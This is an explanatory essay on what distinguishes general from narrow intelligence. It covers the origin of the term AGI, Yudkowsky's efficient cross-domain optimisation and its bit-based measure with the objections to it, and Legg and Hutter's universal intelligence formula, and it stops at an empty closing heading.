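# General intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation, and transfer between domains as its test

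## What is the difference between a general intelligence and a narrow one?

General intelligence is the ability to become competent in a wide range of activities, including some that nothing prepared the person, animal or machine for. A narrow system is competent only in the one or few activities its makers built or trained it for. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the distinction to describe what existing machines lack and to set targets for new ones.

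A pocket calculator is narrow. It multiplies eight-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any human, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. A seven-year-old child multiplies slowly and gets many of the answers wrong, but can hold a conversation, climb trees and pick up the rules of a new playground game in minutes, and could learn to bake bread or read a map if taught.

Asking whether a general system is more intelligent than a narrow one confuses level, which is how well a system does a given task, with range, which is how many different kinds of task it can do or learn to do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), treats level and range as independent dimensions. He compares the calculator with the first large language models, systems that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, which were barely articulate but general.

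*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses a grid to classify systems by performance and generality. The rows give performance, from "emerging" (about as good as an unskilled human) through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults up to superhuman. The percentiles count only people who have the skill in question, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. The two columns are narrow and general. Calculator software is in the narrow column, in a row for tools that are not AI. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is in the same column among the highest performers, and further improvement at Go would not move it to the general column.

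*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) divides generality into five levels, the last of which is a system that can carry out every cognitive task humans can. This seems better than a crude split between narrow and general, since there is no obvious point at which "several tasks" becomes "general".

Level and range are also less independent than the grid suggests, because counting the domains in which a system is competent requires a standard of competence. The child has an enormous range if the standard is passable work, but none if it is work someone would pay for. Morris and colleagues similarly argue that a language model that can write code or do mathematics, but not reliably, has breadth without enough performance. Any statement about how general a system is therefore depends on a threshold, even if the speaker doesn't mention one.

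### The working vocabulary

A *domain* is a family of tasks that share rules and useful knowledge. Baking is one, because knowing what yeast does helps with both loaves and buns. People disagree about where domains end. Pastry might be part of baking or a separate domain, and only if it is separate does using bread-making knowledge to make pastry count as transfer between domains.

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a taxi driver. The *environment* is everything outside the agent that affects how its actions turn out. For the driver, this includes the streets, the weather, the other cars and the passenger. A *goal* is an outcome that the agent's actions favour over others, such as reaching the station before the train leaves. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require feelings or awareness, so a thermostat set to 20 degrees has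 one.

*Optimisation* is steering events towards outcomes that are wanted but unlikely to happen by chance. For example, most ways of packing a car for a holiday leave the boot unable to close, and the packer has to find one of the few that let it close.

A *prior* is what an agent assumes or knows before it meets a task. For example, a traveller in a foreign hotel expects hot water from the tap with the red dot. Priors complicate comparisons between learners, because someone who already knows most of the answer can look like a fast learner while learning very little.

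*Generalisation* is success on new cases. A child who has practised sums such as 14 + 23 and then gets 52 + 36 right without having seen it before has generalised. *Transfer* is a change in performance or learning speed in one domain that comes from learning in another. A Spanish speaker usually learns Italian faster than a Finnish speaker does, which is positive transfer. Transfer can also be negative. *Burro* means donkey in Spanish but butter in Italian, so a Spanish speaker may misread the Italian word.

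A Spanish speaker's head start in learning Italian counts as transfer if the two languages are separate domains, but as generalisation if both are part of a single domain, the Romance languages. The learner's abilities are the same either way. So a claim that a system transfers what it has learned always depends on a claim about where one domain ends and the next begins, and a critic can dispute either claim.

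### Breadth without transfer

*Breadth* is the number and variety of domains in which a system performs well, however it came to do so. It is easy to mistake for transfer, but a system can have one without the other.

An ordinary smartphone of ten years ago could do many different things without being generally intelligent. It did arithmetic, played chess, planned routes and translated menus, and it did several of these better than its owner could. But installing the chess program did not improve the route planner. The phone's breadth came from programmers, who had to write another app when its owner wanted it to do something new.

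According to Goertzel's *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), when the context or specification of a narrow AI system changes a little, a human usually has to reprogram or reconfigure the system before it works as well as it did. A rough practical test of generality is therefore whether the system can adapt to a changed task itself or needs its makers to adapt it.

A person can also show strong transfer but little breadth. For example, someone might know only two languages but have learned the second quickly because they knew the first.

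One can measure breadth by testing a system in many domains and counting the passes. To measure transfer, one must train the system in one domain, test it in another, and compare the result with that of an otherwise identical system that skipped the training. A count of passes cannot replace this comparison. Transfer is especially hard to measure in large language models because their developers train them on text about nearly every subject at once. The computer code in a model's training data may or may not have improved its skill at contract law, and testing the model on contract law will not show whether it did.

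If a system can do a fixed list of jobs, it may not matter how it does them. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition should look at what a system can accomplish and ignore the mechanism. But they also include learning new skills among their requirements for a general system. This makes sense because breadth is a good guide to performance on tasks somebody has already tried, but a poorer guide to tasks nobody thought to include. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026), a survey of definitions, accordingly separates those based on task breadth from those based on transfer. It also notes the long-standing objection to checklists of abilities, which is that a collection of narrow capabilities is not obviously a general intelligence and the list is never complete.

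### Where the term came from

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) first appeared in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper that Mark Gubrud, a graduate student at the University of Maryland, presented at the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. The paper discussed the arms race that might follow if factories could copy themselves and run without people. Gubrud used "advanced artificial general intelligence" to mean systems that equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He did not require them to imitate the brain's design or be conscious. He cared whether they could replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

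Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and the term in use today comes from a separate search for a book title. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on ambitious AI projects under the working title "Real AI". Goertzel knew this would annoy people because narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense, as he put it in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper.

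The accounts differ on the dates. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, put the coinage in 2001 and the book in 2007. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so" for the email and gives 2005 for the book.

Goertzel also explains why the editors passed over "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using for roughly the same idea. The term implies that other AI is "weak", a poor description of a field that included Deep Blue, the computer that had beaten the world chess champion. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind. Goertzel liked that the "general" in AGI recalled the *g* factor, the statistical factor that summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different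 mental tests. The similarity can mislead, because the *g* factor describes how people differ, whereas the "general" in AGI refers to a range of abilities that nearly all people share.

The new name contrasted with narrow AI, meaning the programs of the day that could each handle a single task. Goertzel writes in his 2023 paper that the founders of the field in the 1950s and 1960s mostly wanted something like human general intelligence, but that until very recently every system in practical use was plainly narrow. By the 1990s the larger ambition was disreputable, and Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked about building thinking machines was seen as "a nutcase".

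The book's definition required a system to have some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was created. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, quotes Legg's later, looser version, which requires an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can. This version sets a human standard and no longer mentions learning separately. Goertzel has never thought that "general" could mean unlimited. He says every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

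### Why a forecast needs a definition

Current definitions of intelligence, and of AGI, fall into five broad families.

- Some measure the achievement of goals: Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.
- Some add a charge for resources, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "efficient cross-domain optimization", which MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* paraphrases as optimisation power divided by resources used.
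- Some measure the speed of learning, as the AI researcher François Chollet does when he asks how efficiently a system gains skill at tasks it has not met before.
- Some take human abilities as the standard: for Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, the system must match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.
- Some look to valuable work, as OpenAI's charter does in requiring systems that outperform humans at most work of economic value.

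A machine could satisfy the last of these but fail the third if its makers had trained it separately for each occupation and it learned new ones slowly.

Research can proceed without settling on a definition. MIRI's essay points out that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars for decades with no agreed definition of one. Precise measures of particular things, such as accident rates and distance driven without human help, were enough. But a forecast of "self-driving cars by 2000" would have been right or wrong depending on what it counted as a self-driving car. In 1995 a car called Navlab crossed the United States and steered itself for 98.2% of the way. In 2007 driverless cars finished an urban race while obeying traffic laws. When the essay appeared, Google's cars had covered more than 500,000 miles on their own without an accident but still struggled with snow.

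Forecasts of AGI have this problem on a larger scale. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers two questions. The median answer gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, by 2047. For "full automation of labor", the median was 2116. The 69-year difference between the two answers is much larger than the 13 years by which the first estimate moved closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

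Some of the gap may reflect wording as much as belief, because rephrasing a single definition can move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Forecasters may also be predicting different stages. A computer scientist usually predicts when a capability will first exist, perhaps inside one company, while an economist predicts when it will show up in wages and output. Sarma and colleagues imagine one expert who expects AGI by 2030 and another who expects no major effect on labour until 2045, and note that both could be right.

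The same specification is needed to check announcements that AGI has arrived or, as OpenAI suggested in September 2026, is about to arrive. When Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that "we've achieved AGI", he was answering an interviewer who had defined it as an AI that could build a company worth a billion dollars. Kahn notes that later in the conversation, Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

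Agreeing on a definition would not end the argument about timing. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

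## What does "efficient cross-domain optimisation" mean, and can it be measured?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and co-founded MIRI, proposed his definition of intelligence in a series of blog posts in September and October 2008. He wanted one that applied equally to a person, a beaver, a chess program or natural selection. Under his definition, a system is intelligent to the extent that it brings about outcomes it prefers, in many domains, while using few resources.

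### What each word rules out

The word "optimisation" rules out things that are merely powerful. An asteroid on course for Earth could do more damage than any army, but it isn't steering. If astronomers found it early enough, they could change its path by painting part of it black, which alters how sunlight pushes on it. The asteroid would do nothing to get back on course. A tiger chasing someone does correct its course, following if the person runs and waiting below if they climb a tree.

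A bystander can say that a tiger chasing a person will probably end up next to them, but not which way it will turn next. Yudkowsky treats being able to predict the outcome better than the steps as the practical sign of optimisation. In *Optimization* (2008) he points out that someone playing chess against Deep Blue can predict the computer's victory much more easily than its moves.

"Cross-domain" rules out systems that steer well in only one domain. The tiger copes with running, dodging and hiding, but poisoned meat can kill it, because its evolution did not prepare it for poisoners. Deep Blue could beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, at chess, but it could not have foreseen or prevented Kasparov kicking the computer off the table, which would have taken him far less thought than a game of chess. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's job. A human engineer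 can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure.

The word "efficient" excludes natural selection, which does optimise across domains. It steers towards organisms that leave many descendants, and it works on anything that affects reproduction, from eyesight to venom. But it is inefficient because it tests each design by producing an organism that then survives or dies. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) credits evolution with 3.85 billion years and 10^44 experiments, and claims that human engineers given the same time and number of experiments would produce far better designs than biology has.

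Yudkowsky argues that producing human beings doesn't show that natural selection is efficient, because a maker's abilities are distinct from those of the thing it makes. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, couldn't play chess nearly as well as Deep Blue.

Human engineers are faster partly because they can reject whole classes of design without trying them. For example, they know that a paper bridge can't carry lorries without having to build one. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats this as a hypothesis about how human intelligence works rather than as part of the definition, so the definition also allows for a mind that achieves the same efficiency in some other way.

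Efficiency also has to distinguish intelligence from wealth. Rich people get unlikely things they want, and the economist Robin Hanson asked how optimisation differs from wealth and power. Another reader said that a man who lost his limbs would become less intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that the man would become less powerful. The man's intelligence depends on how well he uses the time, brainpower and abilities he still has.

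This answer works only if we can distinguish the mind from its resources. A reader of Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He can now get far more of what he wants than Einstein can, yet nobody would call him more intelligent. The money is clearly a resource, but the definition doesn't settle whether the password is one too. The password is knowledge, and if all knowledge counts as a resource, an experienced doctor gets no credit for experience.

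### What Yudkowsky wanted from a definition

*Economic Definition of Intelligence?* also lists the standards behind the definition, several of which Yudkowsky explains by comparison with flight. The Turing test counts a machine as intelligent if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. He compares this to saying that anything indistinguishable from a bird can fly, which is true but doesn't help anyone build an aeroplane. He thinks a useful definition would be quantitative and would describe what intelligence does separately from how brains do it. An aircraft designer needs to calculate lift, because seeing that a prototype hasn't left the ground doesn't show how close it came.

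IQ tests are quantitative, but they are calibrated to humans. Yudkowsky compares them to a "Fly-Q" test based on the abilities of the average pigeon, which would have been of little use to the Wright brothers.

He also wanted to compare systems that have different goals. Averaging the utility each one obtains, where utility is a number for how much an agent prefers an outcome, would not work because the scale is arbitrary. Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by five would make it look five times as intelligent without changing its preferences. The measure also shouldn't require an observer to know in advance what a system wants, since people who met an alien machine would have to work that out by watching it.

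The definition should also give credit for creative shortcuts. A company that buys its main rival may be clever, even though a chess player who removes the opponent's queen by hand is cheating. The results should stay close to what impresses people about human intelligence. For example, a very high score should go to something that could build a shell of solar collectors around a star, but not to something that couldn't build a wooden wagon even if it had hands and wanted one.

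Yudkowsky also wanted an operational test, but gave it up because it conflicted with his other aims for the definition. A test needs fixed tasks and rules, which favour some goals over others and make shortcuts count as cheating. He says nobody can calculate optimisation power exactly for any real-world problem, and presents it as an ideal for practical measures to approximate, much as the laws of probability are an ideal for everyday reasoning about evidence.

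### Optimisation power in bits

The calculation in *Measuring Optimization Power* needs a list of possible outcomes and the system's order of preference among them. One counts the outcomes that are at least as good as the one the system achieved, and divides by the total number. The result is the chance that a random pick would have done as well. The score is the negative of its base-2 logarithm:

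optimisation power = −log₂ (share of possible outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

Suppose a driver crossing a town comes to ten junctions and can turn left or right at each. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible routes, and the driver wants the quickest. If all routes count equally and no two take the same time, the scores are:

| Route the driver takes | Share at least as good | Optimisation power |
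|---|---|---|
| Quickest | 1 in 1,024 | 10 bits |
| Second quickest | 2 in 1,024 | 9 bits |
| 32nd quickest | 1 in 32 | 5 bits |
| 512th quickest | 1 in 2 | 1 bit |
| Slowest | All of them | 0 bits |

Each extra bit halves the size of the target, so a twenty-bit target is roughly one in a million outcomes. A driver who chooses a route by tossing coins scores about 1.4 bits on average, so a very low score is not evidence of steering.

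Logarithms keep the numbers manageable and let us add scores for independent tasks, so finding the quickest route through each of two such towns is worth 20 bits in total. But this also means that the same chess program gets a thousand times as many bits for playing a thousand games as for playing one. In a comment under MinibearRex's *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* (2012), a page for rereading the original post, Richard Kennaway suggested measuring bits per second, but then noticed that this rate rises with the speed of the machine, and running a desk calculator a billion times faster would not make it intelligent. Dovetail, a research group working on the theory of agents, nevertheless now uses "optimization power" to mean optimisation per unit of time.

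The formula depends on what the system prefers, and it is easy to cheat by choosing preferences that fit the outcome. Any particular sequence of thirty coin tosses has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring, so one could credit the coin with 30 bits of optimisation by claiming that it wanted the exact sequence it produced. In the comments on *Optimization*, Hanson raised the more general worry that an observer with enough freedom to invent preferences can explain any behaviour as optimisation.

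Yudkowsky answers by considering how long it takes to describe the preferences. Saying that the coin wanted that particular sequence takes as long as stating the sequence, so the wish explains nothing and predicts nothing about the next thirty tosses. "Deep Blue wants to checkmate its opponent" is short and predicts the end of many games. Even a short description of preferences may be unnecessary if there is a simpler explanation. If a coin always lands heads, one can say that without adding that it wants to. This safeguard is reasonable, and it also rules out attributing preferences to the asteroid, since physics predicts its path without them.

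Another limitation is that bits measure how rare an outcome is, which may have little to do with how good it is. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) imagined a problem with solutions valued between 0 and 1, half of them at 0.99 or more. One bit of optimisation gets a value of at least 0.99, and another hundred bits can add at most 0.01.

The score also depends on how finely the system's preferences divide up the world. One reader described an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads on its next toss. This goal distinguishes only two outcomes, so the AI can never score more than about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then surrounds a star with machinery to check that the coin is gone.

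### Why dividing by resources fails

A measure of intelligence has to account for the resources a system uses. As Tim Tyler noted in the comments on *Optimization*, if the measure ignores resources, the best system is usually one that tries every possibility in turn. In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed dividing optimisation power by the resources used.

He gave an example of the problem with this. One mind reaches 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion computer operations, and another reaches 80 bits with two trillion. Both get 40 bits per trillion operations, so they count as equal by this ratio.

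Blind guessing would hit a 40-bit target, which is one outcome in 2^40, after about 1.1 trillion tries on average. If each guess took only one operation, guessing would almost match the first mind. An 80-bit target would take about 1.2 × 10^24 guesses, which is about 600 billion times the two trillion operations the second mind used. In practice a guess takes more than one operation, since the guesser has to produce and check it, so the first mind may be somewhat better than luck. But the second mind's advantage over guessing is still far larger, and the ratio doesn't show this difference.

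The ratio also favours stopping early. A single random guess scores about 1.4 bits on average. If it takes one operation, that is a rate of 1.4 trillion bits per trillion operations, far higher than either mind's. Each further bit takes twice as many guesses as the one before, so a guesser's ratio is highest after one guess.

Yudkowsky didn't defend the division for long. He agreed that the two minds in his example might not be equally well designed, guessed that the second was better, and called the formula "handwaving". Hanson had objected that dividing by resources "makes little sense" and proposed using a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. A bakery's production function would give the number of loaves for any combination of ovens, bakers and flour, so it would show how many loaves another oven would add. A production function for a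 mind would show how its performance on a task changes with more memory or time.

Yudkowsky thought efficiency would be hard to measure for thinking, because its inputs and outputs are not interchangeable like loaves of bread. A second copy of an essay is worth almost nothing to someone who has the first. Economists can use market prices to put unlike things on one scale, but working out what things are worth takes intelligence to do well, so it would be circular to measure an economy's intelligence by its own prices.

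He also doubted that an observer could tell a well-run mind from a badly run one. Suppose a mind gives up two units of processing power to get one unit of memory. Memory may be worth twice as much to it, or the mind may be wasting half of its processing power.

But Yudkowsky conceded the main point. He said he was really ranking systems by how well they perform with the same resources, and that he might have to be "content with a partial ordering among intelligences". In a partial ordering, some pairs may have no ranking. If one chess program beats another while using less time and memory, it ranks higher. If it wins but needs ten times the memory, the two can't be ranked unless someone decides how to weigh memory against playing strength.

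Hanson seems to have been right about the division, and part of his proposal holds up despite Yudkowsky's objections. On a single task, we can plot the bits a system achieves against the computation it uses, without using prices. The curve for blind guessing rises by one bit each time the number of guesses doubles, and a better searcher's curve lies above it. Comparing the minds in Yudkowsky's example would need more data. A commenter pointed out that nobody has said how either would do with the other's resources. Such a curve still doesn't combine different resources or domains into one number.

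### Rare outcomes that are easy to reach

Even on a single task, a high score may take very little intelligence. A reader called Toby compared two tasks, each with an output of ten million bits. In the first, no two neighbouring bits may differ. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all ones and all zeros. That is 1 in 2^9,999,999, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the string has to be a music file that sounds nice. Far more strings qualify, so success scores lower, but composing a good song is hard, while a few lines of code can produce a string of zeros.

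Shane Legg had already made the general point under *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space can be trivial to find if the space has a simple structure, like a smooth hill where every step up leads towards the top, while a larger target in a smaller space may be practically impossible to find if the structure is misleading or gives no guidance.

Yudkowsky replied to Toby that the first task looks easy only to someone who can already see the solution. That person has invented a short program, but so quickly that it didn't feel like work. For a system that could only submit random strings and be told "right" or "wrong", the first task would be harder than the song. How impressive a solution looks depends on who is looking, and Yudkowsky thought a measure of impressiveness should be built from the simpler notion of optimisation.

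He used Deep Blue to make a similar reply to Legg. Once the programmers had finished, they could win another game by pressing a button, but the machine still had to search for its moves in every game. The fair comparison is between Kasparov and Deep Blue, and the programmers' effort is a separate matter.

This does show that how hard a program is to write differs from how much optimisation it does, but it doesn't make the bit count a good measure of a mind. Another reader noted that if the tester gave a graded score instead of just "right" or "wrong", the string of identical bits would again be much easier to find than the song. A program could work along the string, keeping each change that didn't lower the score, and finish after about ten million tests. Blind guessing would need around 2^9,999,999. In his final comment, Legg likewise objected that very simple programs on modest hardware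 could get enormous scores on a measure Yudkowsky had offered as a way to quantify the power of a mind.

Yudkowsky's better defence is that his definition requires optimisation across domains. He told Toby that it is more natural to speak of optimisation when a system succeeds at several problems. The program that prints ten million zeros can't do anything else, so it would score almost nothing on a measure that required breadth. But Yudkowsky offered no formula for combining scores from different domains. Toby pressed him on which domains to include, since the no-free-lunch theorems show that no system can do well in every possible one. Without a list of domains and a way to weight them, the bits measure only success on particular problems and can't by themselves show that a system is intelligent.

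### Which outcomes were likely anyway?

The driver with 1,024 routes was a convenient example because routes can be counted. Most real outcomes vary continuously, so someone has to choose which quantity to measure, and that choice can change the score. Suppose a driver has 60 miles to go, can average any speed between 30 and 60 miles an hour, and wants to arrive early. The driver averages 45. If every speed counts equally, half of the possible outcomes are at least as good, which gives 1 bit. The same drive takes 80 minutes, and the possible times run from 60 to 120 minutes. If every time counts equally, only a third of the outcomes are at least as good, which gives about 1.6 bits.

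*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of attempts to improve the formula, replaces counting with a default probability distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system did nothing or took some standard action. A score of two bits then means that by default there was a one-in-four chance of doing at least this well. For an action with uncertain results, the score is averaged over the possible outcomes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) suggests the related approach of comparing a system with a reference agent, possibly one that always does nothing.

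This is an improvement because it gives a system no credit for results that would have happened without it, and it solves the driver's problem if the traffic has a known pattern. Its weakness is that someone has to supply the default probabilities. One reader of the 2023 review noted that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, so a sensible default must already reflect how hard things are to get in each place. The reader argued that finding this default is "the entire problem", because a task's difficulty is close to what people wanted to measure.

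The same reader imagined two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that delivers a taco. Under the formula, an agent scores an immense number of bits for pressing the first and very few for pressing the second, though both are equally easy to press.

Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation is based on how unexpected a result would be if no optimiser were present. One objection is that a programmer who knows exactly where a program will end up must say it isn't optimising, since nothing it does is surprising. A defender of the measure replied that the programmer can still judge how unexpected the result would be without an optimiser. This reply seems correct, but it means that the score depends on an imagined world as well as the real one.

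Other measures are meant to reflect how much better one outcome is than another. Yudkowsky's formula uses only the order of preference, so the second best of three outcomes gets the same score whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Using utilities would fix this, but their arbitrary scale is again a problem.

The 2023 review considers a formula that measures every utility from the worst outcome, then calculates what share of the expected utility above that level comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Suppose four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The best contributes 3 of the total of 6, so achieving it scores 1 bit. Adding a fifth outcome with a utility of −1,000 and zero probability lowers the worst case, so the best outcome now contributes 1,003 of 4,006 and its score rises to almost 2 bits. The review rejects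 the formula because an impossible outcome can nearly double a system's measured power.

The review also considers work by John Wentworth, who showed that maximising expected utility is mathematically equivalent to making the world easier to describe in a certain code. Description length is measured in bits, which suggests a way to measure optimisation in bits, but the result depends on the arbitrary scale chosen for utility. One action's advantage over another in bits equals its advantage in utility, so doubling the scale doubles the number of bits. The review finds no measure that uses utilities, is unaffected by their arbitrary scale and doesn't depend too heavily on the worst outcome.

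The original formula still gives a clear answer in a small, closed problem with an agreed list of outcomes, such as the 1,024 routes. It is much less help with the questions people usually ask about AI. For example, *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) objects that it can't be used to track the pace of AI development.

### What happened to the definition after 2008

Four years later, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) still used Yudkowsky's full phrase, but made the preferences explicit. It defined intelligence as an agent's capacity for efficient cross-domain optimisation of the world according to its own preferences.

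Yudkowsky is more cautious in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about whether an AI could repeatedly improve its own design, with each improvement helping it make the next, until it far surpassed human abilities. He rebuilds the definition in three steps. He starts with the ability to steer the future, adds breadth to distinguish humans from bees and beavers, then adds speed and low use of computing power to distinguish human engineering from natural selection.

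But he then says he invented the definition for other purposes and it may not suit this one. Historical records contain figures for things like brain size, economic growth and the performance of chess programs, but hardly any for how narrow a target a process hit. He suggests it may be better to start from a rough description, the "smartish stuff coming out of brains" that can play chess, price bonds and work out gravity. Early scientists who wondered why fire was hot could point at burning sticks. If they had begun by defining fire as the release of phlogiston, a substance that turned out not to exist, they would have built a mistaken theory into the question.

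Muehlhauser's MIRI essay of the same year still defined intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used, five years after Yudkowsky had admitted that this division was very naive. Muehlhauser called the definition imprecise and suggested a fix in a footnote. One would choose a standard set of preferences and a standard set of environments, test how well an agent satisfies the preferences in those environments, and subtract a penalty for the resources it uses. One could give more weight to what people care about, such as doing science in our solar system, than to pursuing goals inside a black hole.

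This would avoid the simple division and supply the missing list of domains. It would also bring the definition close to Legg and Hutter's measure of goal achievement, with a penalty for resource use added. But somebody would have to pick the preferences and environments, and a choice based on human concerns would make the measure less independent of human standards than Yudkowsky wanted in 2008.

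Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into prediction and steering in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a 2025 online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Prediction is anticipating what one will observe. Steering is bringing about chosen outcomes. Yudkowsky had earlier called this optimisation.

Prediction is treated separately because it has an objective standard. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue and a 20% chance that it will be grey. If the reward is the probability given to the right answer, reporting these probabilities honestly earns 0.68 on average (0.8 × 0.8 plus 0.2 × 0.2). Claiming to be 100% sure of blue earns 0.8 on average, so this reward encourages overconfidence. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the best strategy is to report 80% and 20%, and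 a forecaster who gave grey no chance scores minus infinity when the sky turns out grey. The total logarithmic score is also the same whether the colour of the sky and the wetness of the ground are treated as one question or two.

Good predictors tend to agree because they are all trying to match the same world, but good steerers may have different goals, as when two equally skilled generals fight for opposite sides. We can judge a steerer only if we know its destination, which Yudkowsky and Soares call a free parameter. This dependence on preferences is also what made optimisation power hard to compare between systems. Scoring prediction separately gives a proper measure of that part of intelligence, but not of steering. The two also overlap in practice, since predicting well may require steering, such as designing experiments and obtaining stronger magnets for them.

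"Efficient" remains only in a narrower, technical sense. Yudkowsky and Soares call an agent "inefficient" if it wastes something it values or passes up a gain that requires no sacrifice. Their example is Aesop's fox, which jumps for some grapes, fails, and decides they must be sour. If the fox then turns down the same grapes when it could get them easily, it has either wasted energy on jumping or missed out on grapes it wanted. This kind of inefficiency is a failure of consistency and is not directly related to how many operations or experiments a system needs to find an answer.

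The basic definition no longer includes "cross-domain" either. The supplement describes the stock market as doing the work of prediction in the narrow domain of short-term share prices, and Stockfish as doing the work of steering in the narrow domain of chess. An "intelligence" is anything that does such work, and its breadth is a separate matter of how much of that work it can do. This makes it easier to say that Stockfish is intelligent at chess and nothing else. Yudkowsky rated natural selection at zero intelligence in 2008 because it is enormously wasteful, but it would now seem to qualify too, since it steers and the definition no longer requires efficiency.

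## How do other definitions treat goals, breadth and limited resources?

Yudkowsky's definition lacked a list of domains and a way to weight them. A year earlier, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) had proposed a measure with both. The measure covers every environment that a computer could simulate and combines an agent's results in all of them into one number, but it doesn't account for resources. Other researchers have made scarce resources central to their definitions, while the definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare machines with people.

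### Legg and Hutter's formula

Legg and Hutter summarised the common features of experts' definitions of human intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical formula, the agent learns its goal from rewards, much as a dog that can't be told its goal learns it from food. After each action, the agent receives a number as its reward, and it tries to make the total as large as possible.

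In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head is the right guess half the time, and zero and two are each right a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after some rounds and changes the guess.

The formula is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

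- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments whose rules a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which is always between 0 and 1.
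- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. It is known as Kolmogorov complexity, and it depends on a "reference machine", which is in effect a choice of programming language.
- Υ is the result, the agent's universal intelligence.

The limit of 1 on total reward keeps the sums finite. The usual alternative is to give later rewards less weight, but then someone has to choose how much less, and that choice determines how far ahead an agent should plan. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

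There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. The term 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces the first four numbers, but its fifth is 58. That answer would be marked wrong on an intelligence test because test-takers are supposed to find the simpler rule, and the weights likewise give higher scores to agents that expect simple rules.

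They favour such agents only on average. In another of the paper's examples, a man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each one. The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no. By the thirteenth note, yes is clearly the intelligent answer, but this time the man shoots anyone who says it. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

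The formula puts simple agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random does worst, apart from any that are trying to fail. Deep Blue also scores very low because it can only play chess. A basic learning program scores higher than Deep Blue. It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and usually repeats the action that has brought the most reward. It would be hopeless at chess, but it can pick up simple patterns in almost any environment.

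A version that remembers one step further back does better still, since it can discover, for example, that alternating between two actions brings reward. If it also plans two steps ahead, it will climb a playground slide, even though climbing brings no reward, because sliding down does.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives the simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

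### A specialist can beat a generalist

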